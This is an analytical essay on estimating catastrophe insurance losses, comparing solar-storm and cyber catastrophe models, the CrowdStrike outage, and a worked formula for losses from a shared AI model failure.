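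The 2025 scenario relies even more on expert judgment than Helios does. Experts helped assess how exposed each city is and how well each country's infrastructure would hold up, and their opinions also informed the estimates of GDP loss at each level. Lloyd's based the likelihood on academic studies and counts of solar flares of different sizes since 1976. Flares are an indirect guide, because coronal mass ejections rather than flares cause the currents in the grid.

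### A probability of 0.7 percent, over one year or five

Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of 17 billion dollars. Dividing this by the average loss gives the probability of the event:

$$\frac{17}{2{,}400} \approx 0.7\%$$

It is less clear whether the 0.7 percent probability covers one year or five. Lloyd's defines probability in its scenario glossary as the chance of the event in the next five years, and Lloyd's (2025) repeated this when it announced the results. But the glossary also gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. The return period is about 700 years and the expected loss is 3.4 billion dollars a year if the 0.7 percent covers five years, or about 140 years and 17 billion dollars a year if it covers one.

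The five-year reading has better support, since Lloyd's states it twice, but it is hard to reconcile with the scenario's mildest level, which Lloyd's matches to the 1989 storm. Love's analysis of eleven solar cycles implies that a storm stronger than the 1989 one occurs about once in 39 years, which is a 12 percent chance in five years. Even as a chance per year, 0.7 percent would be too low. The figure makes sense only if it refers to something rarer than a storm of that strength, such as a storm that also does damage on the scale Lloyd's describes. An insurer that combined the 2.4 trillion dollar loss with a return period from the scientific literature could therefore be multiplying the loss from one event by the frequency of another.

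### Whether the grid fails before its transformers do

Much of the spread comes from an engineering dispute over whether the grid's voltage would collapse before its transformers overheated. A saturated transformer starts to draw extra reactive power within seconds, but its windings take minutes to overheat. If hundreds of transformers draw extra reactive power together, the voltage may collapse across a region before many of them get dangerously hot. The collapse cuts off the alternating voltage, so the transformers stop overheating, and operators can restart the grid in hours or days. If the grid holds, the current may keep heating the most exposed transformers through the rest of the storm, and the resulting damage could cause a longer blackout than a voltage collapse would have.

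The best-known case for widespread damage is the engineer John Kappenman's 2010 estimate that an extreme storm would put 365 large American transformers at risk and could leave millions of people without power for months or years. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed this worst case a year later and was not convinced that it was plausible. Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering estimated in 2013 that 13 of the country's 600 transformers, or about 2 percent, were at risk. Kappenman's figure is about 16 percent of the transformers that Oughton and colleagues counted in the United States. They note that his critics mostly accept the long replacement times but dispute how many transformers would need replacing.

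Assessments of the damage a severe solar storm would cause still differ widely. *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025), from the advocacy group Secure the Grid, warns that the next extreme storm could collapse the American grid and kill millions of people. *Notice to Market Participants Completion of Ontario GIC Assessment*, from IESO, the operator of Ontario's grid, reports much milder results. In a simulation of the benchmark storm, voltages stayed within acceptable limits and every transformer within its emergency rating. The benchmark represents roughly a 100-year event, so this result does not contradict a warning about larger storms.

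The storm of 1989 provides evidence for both sides. Quebec's grid collapsed in about 90 seconds and most of its equipment survived, although voltage surges from the collapse damaged two transformers. In New Jersey the grid stayed up, and a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant overheated so badly that its owner had to remove it from service. A collapse also protects only the transformers inside the area that loses power. During the storms of October 2003, twelve transformers in South Africa, which is at a magnetic latitude similar to Florida's, were damaged badly enough to be removed.

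None of the loss estimates calculates whether voltage collapse or transformer damage from heating would happen first. The 2013 study models heating but leaves out voltage collapse, as does the later grid model by Oughton and colleagues. Helios assumes a collapse and then different amounts of damage. To settle the question, researchers would need to simulate voltage and heating together, using the real design of each transformer, and run more tests of how much current a transformer can withstand. Until then, loss estimates will depend largely on the modeler's assumption about whether collapse or damage would happen first.

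### The size of the blackout explains most of the difference

The estimates agree much better on the daily cost per person without power than on how many people lose power. The widest blackout in the 2017 study by Oughton, Skelton and colleagues affects 66 percent of the United States population, or about 218 million people, and costs the country 41.5 billion dollars a day, or about 190 dollars per person affected. The later grid model's 250-year storm affects 5.7 million people and costs 2.04 billion dollars a day, or about 360 dollars per person affected. The first blackout affects 38 times as many people at about half the cost per person, so its daily total is about 20 times as large.

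In the less damaging variant of Helios, 744 transformers fail or trip and 90 million people lose power, or about 121,000 people per transformer. Multiplying that figure by the number of days each transformer is out of service, and adding the results, gives about 1.7 billion person-days without power.

| Estimate | Days without power, summed over people | US loss | Loss per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
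| 2017 study, widest blackout, one day | 218 million | $41.5 billion | $190 |
| Later grid model, 250-year storm, one day | 5.7 million | $2.04 billion | $360 |
| Helios, less damage | 1.7 billion | $419 billion | $240 |
| Helios, more damage and slower repairs | 9.8 billion | $2,379 billion | $240 |

The Helios losses in the table include indirect losses within the United States, as the other two estimates do. The estimates use prices from different years, and the cap of one day's GDP lowers the 2017 figure. The cost per person still varies by a factor of less than two, while the number of days without power varies by a factor of more than 1,700.

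This agreement is not strong evidence that the cost per person is right, because all of these estimates start from the output of the places that lose power and add losses along supply chains. They would share any error in that approach. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Oughton and Skelton worked on both Helios and the 2017 study, and Oughton led the later grid model. The comparison does show that the estimates disagree over how many people would lose power and for how long. Better economics would do little to narrow the range until engineers can answer those two questions.

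### What the storms of 1859 and 1989 can test

The storm of 1859 is useful for estimating how strong a storm can be, but not what a blackout would cost, because there were no power grids then. It gave telegraph operators electric shocks and disabled much of the telegraph network in North America and Europe for two days. Some lines kept working with their batteries disconnected, powered by the current the storm induced.

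The Quebec blackout is the best test available. It left six million people without electricity for about nine hours and cost the power company a net 13.2 million dollars, including 6.5 million for damaged equipment. Lloyd's 2013 study mistakenly gave the cost as 13.2 billion Canadian dollars. Windows to the Universe's *The Cost of a Blackout Caused by Space Weather* puts the cost to the company's customers at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

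At 190 dollars per person per day, a nine-hour outage for six million people would cost

$$6{,}000{,}000 \times 190 \times \frac{9}{24} \approx 430 \text{ million dollars}$$

or somewhat less in the prices of 1989. This is compatible with the upper part of the estimated range, so the cost per person passes a rough test.

Some of the totals agree much less well with real storms. Lloyd's equates the mildest level of the 2025 scenario with the 1989 storm. That level involves less than a week of disruption and some low-level electrical interference, yet its estimated global cost is 1.2 trillion dollars. Lloyd's puts the damage and lost revenue in 1989 at hundreds of millions of dollars, less than a thousandth as much. *The impact of space weather on the national-scale power grid* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a storm on the scale of the 1989 Quebec storm would cost the United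 Kingdom 3.9 to 5.6 percent of its GDP, though the damage in 1989 was largely confined to Quebec.

A storm of the same strength could do more harm now, because businesses depend more on electricity and satellites, or because it could hit a less prepared country. It could also do less harm if utilities have strengthened their grids since, as Hydro-Québec's *In March 1989, Québec experienced a blackout caused by a solar storm* says the company did. A single old storm is therefore a weak test, but an estimate more than a thousand times the recorded loss still needs an explanation of what has changed so much.

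### What a mild outcome proves

The G5 storm of May 2024 produced the highest induced currents in NERC's records, which go back to 2013. Olson (2026), in *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid*, reports that the grid served all of its customers for the full three days. Companies reported only five equipment events: two pieces of voltage-support equipment and one device that protects against high voltage went out of service, one generator shut down, and operators reduced the output of another. NERC also found that the power companies' own models matched the measured currents well, though it wants to check more areas. Oughton and colleagues had less success with a model built mostly from public data, so some of the uncertainty in published estimates may arise because modelers lack information that companies already have.

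The good outcome in May 2024 is weak evidence about the fragility curve that matters in a larger storm. The current exceeded 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions, but NERC measured it in the neutral connection to the ground, which carries the current from all three phases. A neutral current of 90 amperes is about 30 per phase. The curve in the later grid model reaches a 50 percent chance of failure at 75 amperes per phase. At 30 amperes, it gives about 3 percent at most, unless the transformer is old, so there would have been few failures in May 2024 even if the curve were exactly right.

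The May 2024 storm should therefore change an analyst's mind only slightly. Suppose the analyst thinks the severe and mild views of transformer damage are equally likely. Suppose also that such a storm would pass without a blackout 80 percent of the time if the severe view is right, and 99 percent of the time if the mild view is right. After one storm without a blackout, the probability of the severe view falls from 50 to 45 percent. Five in a row would reduce it to 26 percent, if each storm were an independent test. An advocate of the severe view could reasonably put the 80 percent even higher, because the storm's peak was only about a 1-in-12.5-year event.

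Precautions also made the outcome milder. Transpower (2024), which runs New Zealand's grid, switched off some circuits to protect equipment and reported no effect on supply. The highest current after the switching was about 113 amperes, at a transformer in Dunedin. A simulation in *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 Gannon G5* (Mac Manus, 2025) put the peak without the switching at about 200 amperes. That is a reduction from about 67 to 38 amperes per phase. On the American fragility curve, with the wider of its two spreads, the chance of failure would drop from 41 to 8 percent. The curve is untested, so these percentages only illustrate how much a precaution could matter.

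Transpower's *Space weather event passes* (2025) reports that New Zealand used the same approach in a weaker storm in November 2025, again with no loss of supply. A loss model that left out such precautions would overestimate New Zealand's losses. But the precautions depend on warning time and trained staff, and the Helios storm arrives too fast for operators to complete their own precautions. A model that attributed the mild outcome of 2024 to the equipment rather than the precautions would underestimate the losses from a storm like that.

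### Too uncertain for a price

The estimates are far too unreliable for setting a premium. The insured loss in Helios ranges from 55 to 334 billion dollars, and a defensible return period for the storm ranges from about 50 years to more than 1,000. Combining the lower loss with a return period of 1,000 years gives an expected loss of 55 million dollars a year. Combining the higher loss with a return period of 50 years gives 6.7 billion, about 120 times as much. An insurer could narrow this range by studying its own policies, but not enough to set the price mainly by calculation.

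The estimates are more useful for deciding where to look first, though they conflict here too. The 2013 study and Helios both find high risk in New York and parts of the Midwest. The 2013 study also finds high risk along the Gulf Coast, partly because seawater strengthens the electric field near the shore. Helios gives the oil and gas states around the Gulf relatively low scores. Its scores include only latitude and rock, so the disagreement comes from omitting seawater and could be resolved with existing knowledge.

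An AI loss model would begin with less knowledge at every step. Physicists can calculate the current a given storm drives through a transformer, but the Helios estimates of insured loss from one storm still vary sixfold because nobody knows how much equipment would break or how long repairs would take. Analysts have no comparable calculation of how a flaw in a foundation model would affect each business that uses it. If an AI estimate has a much narrower range than Helios does, its authors probably varied fewer assumptions.

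The transformer dispute also has a close parallel in AI. After a faulty update, a service may make wrong decisions for weeks unless it crashes. In the earlier example of a lender with 100 wrong decisions a day, a crash at the end of the first day would limit the total to 100, instead of 3,000 after a month. Developers could make a service shut down automatically when its answers look abnormal, causing a short outage to prevent a longer problem. Whether the shutdown would come early enough depends on the fault, and a fault that produces plausible answers might never trigger it. Two analysts who agree on everything else could therefore estimate very different losses if one assumes an early shutdown and the other assumes a month of undetected errors.

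Past AI outages that did little harm are weak evidence about larger failures, for the same reasons that the May 2024 storm is weak evidence about larger storms. The outages may have been too short to do much damage, and staff may have kept the work going by hand. New Zealand's engineers had a model of the grid, so they could estimate how much current their precautions had avoided. A business that gets through an AI outage could simply record how many cases its staff handled by hand, so that an insurer could judge the effect of cutting those staff.

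## What happened when insurers modelled cyber catastrophes in the same way

Insurers sell policies against cyberattacks and computer failures, and a single attack or faulty update can hit thousands of policyholders at once. To estimate the combined losses, insurers adapted the methods they use for hurricanes. Their cyber models are the closest precedent for an AI loss model, because the hazard is man-made, changes from year to year and spreads through software dependencies rather than across a region.

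### From a list of suppliers to a simulated loss

A cyber catastrophe model begins with a list of single points of failure, which are technologies that many companies share, such as a cloud provider, an operating system or a payment processor. The modeler estimates which policyholders depend on each one, partly by scanning their systems from outside, and then writes scenarios in which it fails. CyberCube, which sells one of the leading models, builds each scenario from an attacker, a method, a shared technology and the resulting harm (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, *AI Catastrophe Risk*, CyberCube, 2026). *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019), a study of US losses by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, used CyberCube's catalogue, which then had 23 scenarios. A long outage at a leading cloud provider was among the five costliest, at 14.3 billion dollars.

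For each scenario, the modeler has to assume how many companies go down and for how long. In a simplified outage, the insured loss is

$$L = N\,u\,f\,g\,(d - w)$$

Here $N$ is the number of policyholders, $u$ the share that use the failed provider, and $f$ the share of those users that go down, which modelers call the footprint. Each affected company loses income $g$ per hour, the outage lasts $d$ hours, and the policy pays nothing for the first $w$ hours, known as the waiting period. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, 30 percent use the provider and 20 percent of those go down for 24 hours. If each loses 20,000 dollars an hour and the waiting period is 10 hours, the insurer pays 600 companies for 14 hours each, or 168 million dollars in total. A second modeler who doubles both the footprint and the length of the outage gets 912 million, more than five times as much.

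A full model also applies deductibles and limits, and adds costs such as investigating an attack and restoring data. The modeler then gives each scenario a frequency, simulates many thousands of years and ranks the years by loss, as for solar storms. But the modeler can derive a solar storm's footprint from physics, and has to rely heavily on expert judgment for a cyberattack.

### Three models of one market

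Guy Carpenter has repeatedly run the same portfolio through three commercial models to see how far they agree. Its *Behind the Firewall* (2025) scaled up a database of 8.5 million policies to represent the whole market in 2024, when insurers collected about 16.6 billion dollars in cyber premiums worldwide.

| Model | 1-in-50-year insured loss | 1-in-200-year insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $24.9 billion | $45.6 billion |
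| Guidewire's Cyence | $9.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Moody's | $6.7 billion | $20.1 billion |

For a 1-in-200-year loss, the highest estimate is 2.3 times the lowest, and for a 1-in-50-year loss it is 3.7 times. The disagreement looks larger when expressed as a frequency. A loss of about $24 billion happens at least once every 50 years on average in CyberCube's model, once every 200 years in Cyence and even less often in the Moody's model.

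In 2023 the same exercise put the 200-year loss at 15.6 to 33.4 billion dollars. Both ends of the range have since risen by about a third, although no cyber catastrophe occurred in that time. Guy Carpenter attributes the increase partly to companies buying more cover and partly to changes in the models. Because of the model changes, an insurer's estimated 200-year loss could rise even if it sold no extra policies.

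The regional results support the idea that spreading policies across regions offers insurers little protection against digital failures. In CyberCube's model, the separate 200-year losses for North America, Europe, Asia-Pacific and the rest of the world add up to 46.8 billion dollars, only 3 percent more than the worldwide 200-year loss. If losses in the regions were independent, the worldwide figure would be well below the sum. Spreading policies helps somewhat more in the Moody's model, where the worldwide loss is 13 percent below the sum of the regional losses.

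The newer estimates each use a single model, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed. Guy Carpenter (2025), working with Guidewire, put the 100-year loss from one event in the United States at $9.9 billion. That is 2.5 to 3 times the insured loss from NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. *Cygenesis* (2026), from another reinsurance broker, Howden Re, used a later version of CyberCube's model to compare cyber with US property insurance. It estimated that once every 10 to 18 years, cyber losses would be as high relative to premiums as property losses were in 2005 or 2017, when several major hurricanes struck.

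Howden Re adds that actual cyber catastrophe losses have stayed far below that level. This contradicts the modelled estimates less than it seems to, because two decades could pass without such a year by chance. The probability of that is 12 percent if such years occur once in 10 years on average, and 32 percent if they occur once in 18 years.

### Why the models disagree

Two of Guy Carpenter's studies looked for reasons the models disagreed. One of them, *Under the Lens* (2023), calculated the average annual loss for each company in a large sample using all three models, then used machine learning to find which company characteristics predicted a wide spread between the results. Revenue was the strongest predictor, followed by industry. The models disagreed most about companies with revenue below $5 million, because little information is available about the technology small firms use, and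 each modeler fills the gap differently.

Some differences come from how each modeler divides up the world. For cloud outages, Moody's used three regions. CyberCube used five to determine an outage's footprint and a different six to determine its severity. Guidewire worked country by country, and by state or province in the United States and Canada. An outage confined to one part of the US would therefore affect a different set of companies in each model.

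A year later, Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) extended the comparison to extreme losses, using 50,000 sample policies. The models agreed no better there, because the three modelers have different ideas about what would cause such an event and how big it could get. The analysts had thought agreement might improve, since a fairly small group of large companies accounts for most of the loss in the worst events. In their latest updates, Guidewire had removed some of its most severe events as implausible, while CyberCube had increased the number of companies affected in its largest scenarios. The 2023 study had described the models as gradually converging, but the 2024 study found that this was no longer clear.

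In the 2025 comparison, the three models were fairly close on mass data theft, which has many precedents. They were furthest apart on cloud failures because there have been few of them. CyberCube treated a catastrophic cloud failure as about as costly as a catastrophic ransomware attack, while Moody's gave it the lowest losses of the three. A failure of a widely used AI model is much more like a cloud failure than a data theft, so an AI loss model would start where cyber modelers agree least.

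The true uncertainty is also wider than the gap between the models. Each company supplied one preferred estimate, whereas the Helios storm scenario varied its assumptions and got a sixfold range for insured losses. All three models were also built mainly on American data and run on the same portfolio. Coalition, an insurer with a competing model, objects that Guy Carpenter's 2023 portfolio was synthetic, and that using location or revenue in place of data on actual technology can distort or inflate the loss estimates. An error of that kind would affect all three results, so closer agreement between them would not have ruled it out. Guy Carpenter itself says the models have not been tested against a large catastrophe.

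### Twenty-four cyber catastrophes

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to compare such estimates with history. Johansmeyer looked for every cyber event since 1998 that hit a significant number of victims and cost at least 800 million dollars in 2025 prices. He found 24, with combined losses of about 356 billion dollars, or 188 billion before adjusting for inflation. His summary by category adds up to about 378 billion, so the total is approximate. The figures cover the whole economic loss, of which insurers pay only a part.

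Johansmeyer uses this record to argue that people exaggerate the danger. His 27 years of cyber catastrophes cost only slightly more than the 320 billion dollars he gives for natural disasters in 2024 alone. In a later talk, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026), he puts that single year at 635.8 billion, which would make the contrast even stronger. Cyber losses have also fallen. Events from 1998 to 2004 account for 82 percent of the total, and no event since 2009 has reached the average loss of 14.8 billion. He contrasts this history with a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world economy 3.5 trillion dollars over five years, about ten times the losses from all 24 events. This contrast also fits his earlier argument that digital damage is easier to reverse than physical damage.

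Johansmeyer admits that the individual estimates are weak. Many come from popular articles listing the worst computer viruses, and ten of the events have only one estimate or several identical ones. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, the estimates ranged from 250 million dollars to "several billions," and he chose 1 billion, which he calls "loosely ring-fenced guesswork." The two largest events, SoBig and MyDoom, make up 41 percent of the total. For both, he chose high estimates that agreed with those of mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear.

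If the early estimates are too high, cyber catastrophes have cost even less than he thinks, which supports one half of his argument, but the decline since 2004 is also smaller, which weakens the other half. Losses averaged 42 billion dollars a year from 1998 to 2004 and 1.5 billion a year from 2009 to 2024. Even if every early estimate were ten times too high, losses would still have fallen, because the early average would be 4.2 billion.

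The decline may be partly due to a change in how criminals work. Most of the early events were viruses and worms that spread by themselves to anyone they could reach. Many attackers now break into one company at a time and demand money, and the record leaves out large losses with a single victim. Howden Re counted 1,460 posts in 2020 on the sites where extortionists publish stolen data, and 8,158 in 2025. Johansmeyer is right to leave these attacks out of a list of catastrophes, but because they have grown, the decline in catastrophes does not show that attackers have become less capable.

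### What 27 years can rule out

The usual reply to Johansmeyer is that a short record can't exclude a much larger event, and the arithmetic supports it. If a type of event has not happened in 27 years, the 95 percent upper bound on its frequency is 3.0 divided by 27, or about once in nine years. A 27-year period has an 87 percent chance of containing no 200-year event and a 58 percent chance of containing no 50-year event. The record would look much the same whether CyberCube's model or the Moody's model were right.

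The modelled losses are also closer to the historical record than they first appear. Guy Carpenter's comparison implies that insurers paid 3.3 to 4.0 billion dollars for NotPetya in 2025 prices, and Johansmeyer puts its total cost at 13 billion, so insurance covered roughly 25 to 30 percent. At the same share, the three models' 200-year insured losses would mean economic losses of about 65 to 180 billion. The largest event in Johansmeyer's record, SoBig, cost 73 billion by his estimate. The highest of the three commercial estimates is about two and a half times that amount, while the Lloyd's scenario is almost 50 times that amount.

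Extrapolating from the record to losses of that size gives very different results depending on the curve chosen, as it does for solar storms. A simple power law fitted to the 24 losses implies an event costing at least a trillion dollars about once in 40 years, while an equally simple lognormal fit implies one less than once in 5,000 years. Both fits also treat the losses of 1998 to 2004 as typical of the future, which Johansmeyer has good reason to doubt.

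His record is therefore useful evidence against expecting enormous cyber losses every few years, but it has very little bearing on how much capital an insurer should hold against a 200-year loss.

### The CrowdStrike outage as a test

The global IT outage that Zurich gives as its example of a shared dependency began on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. The update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft figure reported in *CrowdStrike event to cost cyber insurers up to $1.5bn* (Wells, 2024). The event is a good test for an AI loss model because an AI developer could send out a faulty update in the same way, with no attacker involved.

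Estimates of the economic loss differ widely. Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, healthcare accounted for $1.94 billion of this, finance for $1.15 billion and air travel for $0.86 billion. Johansmeyer uses Cyence's estimate of $1.7 billion for the entire event, which is less than Parametrix's figure for healthcare alone. He rejects Parametrix's total largely because it conflicted with what insurers expected to pay.

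That reason is questionable, because insurers can pay little even when the economic loss is large. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the Fortune 500 losses, or 540 million to 1.08 billion dollars, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). One cause was that many policies have a waiting period of roughly 12 hours before coverage begins, and Guy Carpenter reports that 90 percent of systems were working again within 12 hours. The other 10 percent could still have been as many as 850,000 machines.

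The waiting period makes insured losses very sensitive to the length of an outage. With a 10-hour wait, a company that is down for 12 hours can claim for two of them, while a company that is down for 24 hours can claim for 14, seven times as many. The CrowdStrike outage was mild for insurers partly because most customers recovered at about the time cover would have begun, and a slightly slower repair could have made insured losses much larger.

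Within a week of the CrowdStrike event, CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay 400 million to 1.5 billion dollars. Its model's loss curve placed a loss of that size between a 1-in-2-year and a 1-in-6-year event, according to Artemis' *CyberCube estimates insured losses from CrowdStrike event at $400m to $1.5bn*. CyberCube also said that the event could be the largest single loss in the 20-year history of insurance that expressly covers cyber risks. These statements look inconsistent, because a loss that large should have occurred between three and ten times in 20 years if it happens once every two to six years.

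Growth in the market explains most of the difference. Guy Carpenter's clients increased their cyber premiums by about 23 percent a year from 2014, so the same failure would have cost insurers far less in the past. If the chance of a loss that large rises in proportion to premiums, and premiums grew at that rate throughout, the 20 years are equivalent to only about five years at the market's 2024 size. The model predicts between one and three such losses in five years, and one occurred.

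So the model passes, but the test covers only the ordinary end of its loss curve. A loss of 3 to 10 percent of annual premiums doesn't show whether the 200-year loss is nearer to 20 billion dollars or 46 billion. CyberCube also placed the outage on its curve after it had happened, which is much easier than anticipating it. Guy Carpenter criticizes all the vendors for lacking good models of accidental failures, because they have concentrated on attacks. The outage was an accidental failure, and it may have been the market's largest event.

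The affected computers crashed with a blue error screen, but a faulty AI update that only produced wrong answers would never start the waiting period, so the formula for $L$ would give an insured loss of zero however much harm the answers did. A modeler would need different scenarios to estimate claims under other kinds of policy.

### Six families of AI event

CyberCube has begun to extend its catalogue to AI. Laux and colleagues conclude that AI risk overlaps with cyber risk but goes beyond it, mainly because an AI system can cause harm without an attacker and while working as designed. They sort AI events into six families.

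| Family | What goes wrong | One of the report's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way the AI was built, or what it reproduces, breaks the law | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors |
| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | The AI makes a bad decision itself | An Air Canada chatbot that offered a refund the airline did not provide |
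| AI physical perils | A bad decision injures people or damages property | A Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI to deceive people or attack systems | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A shared model or the technology behind it fails, or someone withdraws it | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 |

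The report gives only categories, with no frequency, footprint or modelled loss for any of them. Its dollar amounts come from individual incidents and lawsuits. CyberCube's cyber catalogue was already further along by 2019, when each of its scenarios produced a loss estimate.

Most of the examples involve one company and its customers or victims, so they provide little evidence about accumulation. The sixth family matters most for a catastrophe model, because one failure there could affect every user of an AI model at the same time. Some events in the fifth family, such as a worm that uses AI to attack many companies, could also spread widely, but a deepfake aimed at one finance department could not.

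A widely available model can become unavailable without a technical fault, as happened with Fable 5. Laux and colleagues describe the case as the first time the US government directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short a time for many businesses to have come to depend on it, so the case is poor evidence about losses. But the shutdown lasted until July 1, when the model returned with new safeguards after several weeks of negotiations. That is far longer than the outages for which AI companies publish incident records, and restoring a backup could not have ended the shutdown.

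The families also overlap, which would cause trouble in a simulation. Suppose a faulty update makes a model misread medical reports. At one health insurer, staff follow the model's advice and reject valid claims. At another, the model rejects the claims itself. The update is also a supply chain failure, so a single event causes losses in three families. A modeler who gave each family its own frequency and simulated them separately would spread these losses over different years and underestimate the worst year. For a simulation, the modeler should start from the shared cause and trace it into each family. The families are more useful for working out which policies might have to pay, and the report includes a grid for this.

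Howden Re expects AI to affect cyber insurance mainly by making attacks more frequent, and less by making single events larger. Criminals so far seem to use AI mostly to speed up familiar techniques. The forecast covers AI as a tool for attackers and includes no estimate of what would happen if a shared model failed, so it doesn't contradict CyberCube's concern about the sixth family.

All of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject. CyberCube sells models to insurers, and Guy Carpenter and Howden Re earn money arranging reinsurance. Johansmeyer, who argues that the fears are exaggerated, is also a reinsurance broker and believes those fears keep investors out of cyber insurance. These interests are a reason to prefer estimates whose assumptions outsiders can check, though they don't make the figures wrong. CyberCube's AI report can't be checked in this way yet because it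 contains no estimates.

Quantifying the sixth family would require a map of which business processes depend on which AI model. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what the company uses it for. A scan therefore helps estimate $u$, the share of companies that use the provider, but barely helps estimate $g$, what each of them loses per hour. CyberCube expects even well-intentioned answers to a questionnaire to be wrong or incomplete, and suggests observing customers' systems from the inside, more often and with their consent.

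## A worked loss estimate for one shared AI failure

Even without a full catastrophe model, analysts can make a rough estimate of the loss from a shared AI failure with a short formula. Suppose that a widely used AI model develops a serious fault, either an outage or an update that makes its answers unusable. The loss to the economy is

$$L = Y\,r\,f\,h\,d\,m$$

Here $Y$ is the economy's daily output, $r$ is the share of that output that relies on the model, and $f$ is the share of the model's users whose process fails. Those affected lose a share $h$ of their output for $d$ days, and $m$ scales up this direct loss to include losses to their suppliers and customers. Nagaraj and Lee use a similar formula for a single AI agent, adapted from the way banks estimate losses on loans. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm reaches.

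All the inputs in this table are illustrative. Daily output is 80 billion dollars in every case, roughly that of the United States.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output relying on the model ($r$) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of users whose process fails ($f$) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of their output lost ($h$) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Days ($d$) | 0.25 | 2 | 20 |
| Multiplier for indirect losses ($m$) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
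| **Loss from the event** | $26 million | $4.3 billion | $384 billion |
| Chance of the event per year | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| **Expected loss per year** | $26,000 | $43 million | $19 billion |

The middle case comes to about $2.2 billion a day, close to the $2.04 billion that Oughton and colleagues estimated for a 250-year solar storm. The similarity is a coincidence of the chosen inputs, so it isn't evidence that the two dangers are alike.

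### Where the spread comes from

The high loss is about 15,000 times the low one. Duration accounts for a factor of 80, and no other input to the loss accounts for more than a factor of 6. The high and low probabilities also differ by a factor of 50, so the expected losses differ by a factor of more than 700,000.

Setting every input to its low value, or every input to its high value, overstates the likely range of losses. Suppose the five inputs to the loss are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its high value. The chance that all five do is about 1 in 3 million.

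Sampling gives a fairer range. The analyst draws a value for each input at random, multiplies them, repeats this thousands of times and looks at the spread of the results. If each input follows a lognormal distribution with a 90 percent chance of falling between its low and high values, a formula gives the same answer. Let $w_i$ be the natural logarithm of input $i$'s high value divided by its low value, and let every pair of inputs have correlation $\rho$ on the logarithmic scale. The 90 percent range for the loss then has a ratio of $e^W$ between its ends, where

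$$W = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\rho \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j}$$

| Correlation between inputs | 90% range for the loss | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.23–43 billion | 180 |
| 0.5 | $0.07–150 billion | 2,300 |
| 1 | $0.026–384 billion | 15,000 |

The low and high cases therefore assume that the inputs always move together. Some probably do to a degree. A longer failure exhausts more firms' backlogs and manual fallbacks, so $f$ should rise with $d$. But firms also find workarounds after a week or two, which would lower $h$ in long failures. Long failures are also presumably rarer than short ones, so pairing 20 days with a 5 percent annual chance makes the high case doubly pessimistic.

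When the inputs are sampled independently, the mean loss is about 11 billion dollars, two and a half times the middle case, because a few very long failures raise the average. If the chance of a failure is 1 percent a year, the expected annual loss is 110 million dollars instead of 43 million.

Analysts can use the same formula to rank which inputs are most worth measuring. If they knew the duration exactly, the independent range would shrink from 180-fold to 17-fold. If they instead knew the exact share of output that relies on the model, it would shrink only to 150-fold. This ranking depends on the assumed ranges, so it can change as data replace them.

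### How much output relies on one model

Most surveys of AI use count firms. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8 percent of businesses that manage their spending through the company Ramp paid for AI in October. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives in four countries and put the share of firms using AI at 69 percent.

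Some of the differences come from question wording. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census question covered only AI used for "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it was broadened to any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the effect on firms with at least 250 employees, where reported AI use rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent by February 2026. After an executive order, the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead on October 19, 2026, and the new wording may disrupt the series again.

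None of these figures is $r$, because a firm that uses AI does not rely on it for everything it makes. Use is quite shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Kharazian found that the median firm spends about 16 dollars per employee per month on AI, while the top 1 percent of firms spend about 10,200 dollars and account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 45 percent of workers use AI for their jobs, but that fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them.

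Hours of work are a better measure. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports survey results showing that generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026. If an assisted hour produces about as much value as any other, 6.3 percent of output relies on generative AI of some kind.

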